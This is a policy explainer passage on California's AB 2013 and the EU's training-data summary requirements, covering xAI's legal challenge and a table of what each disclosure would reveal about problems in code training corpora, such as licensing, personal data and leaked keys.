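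The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but xAI is challenging it. The company sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and hadn't published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from CAIDP, an AI policy group that supports the law.

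Neither summary would reveal much about the problems in a code corpus.

| Question | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use The Stack v3? | Yes, if it was one of the larger public datasets | Probably, as a source |
| Does the data include copyrighted code? | Only indirectly, through the section on opt-outs | Yes |
| Are the licence labels correct? | No | No |
| Does the code contain personal data? | No specific answer | Yes or no, under a narrow definition |
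| Does it contain working keys? | No | No |
| Does it contain malware or planted files? | At most, general measures against illegal content | At most, a general description of data cleaning |

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information. It uses the definition in the state's privacy law, which excludes much "publicly available" information. A developer might therefore answer "no" for a corpus full of names and email addresses from public repositories.

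The summaries help most when a developer names a public dataset. If a developer discloses that it used The Stack v3, anyone can read the warnings in the documentation, search the files for their own phone number and check the licence labels. If the developer crawled the code itself, it may be able to comply by listing GitHub as a source, and outsiders would have no files to inspect.
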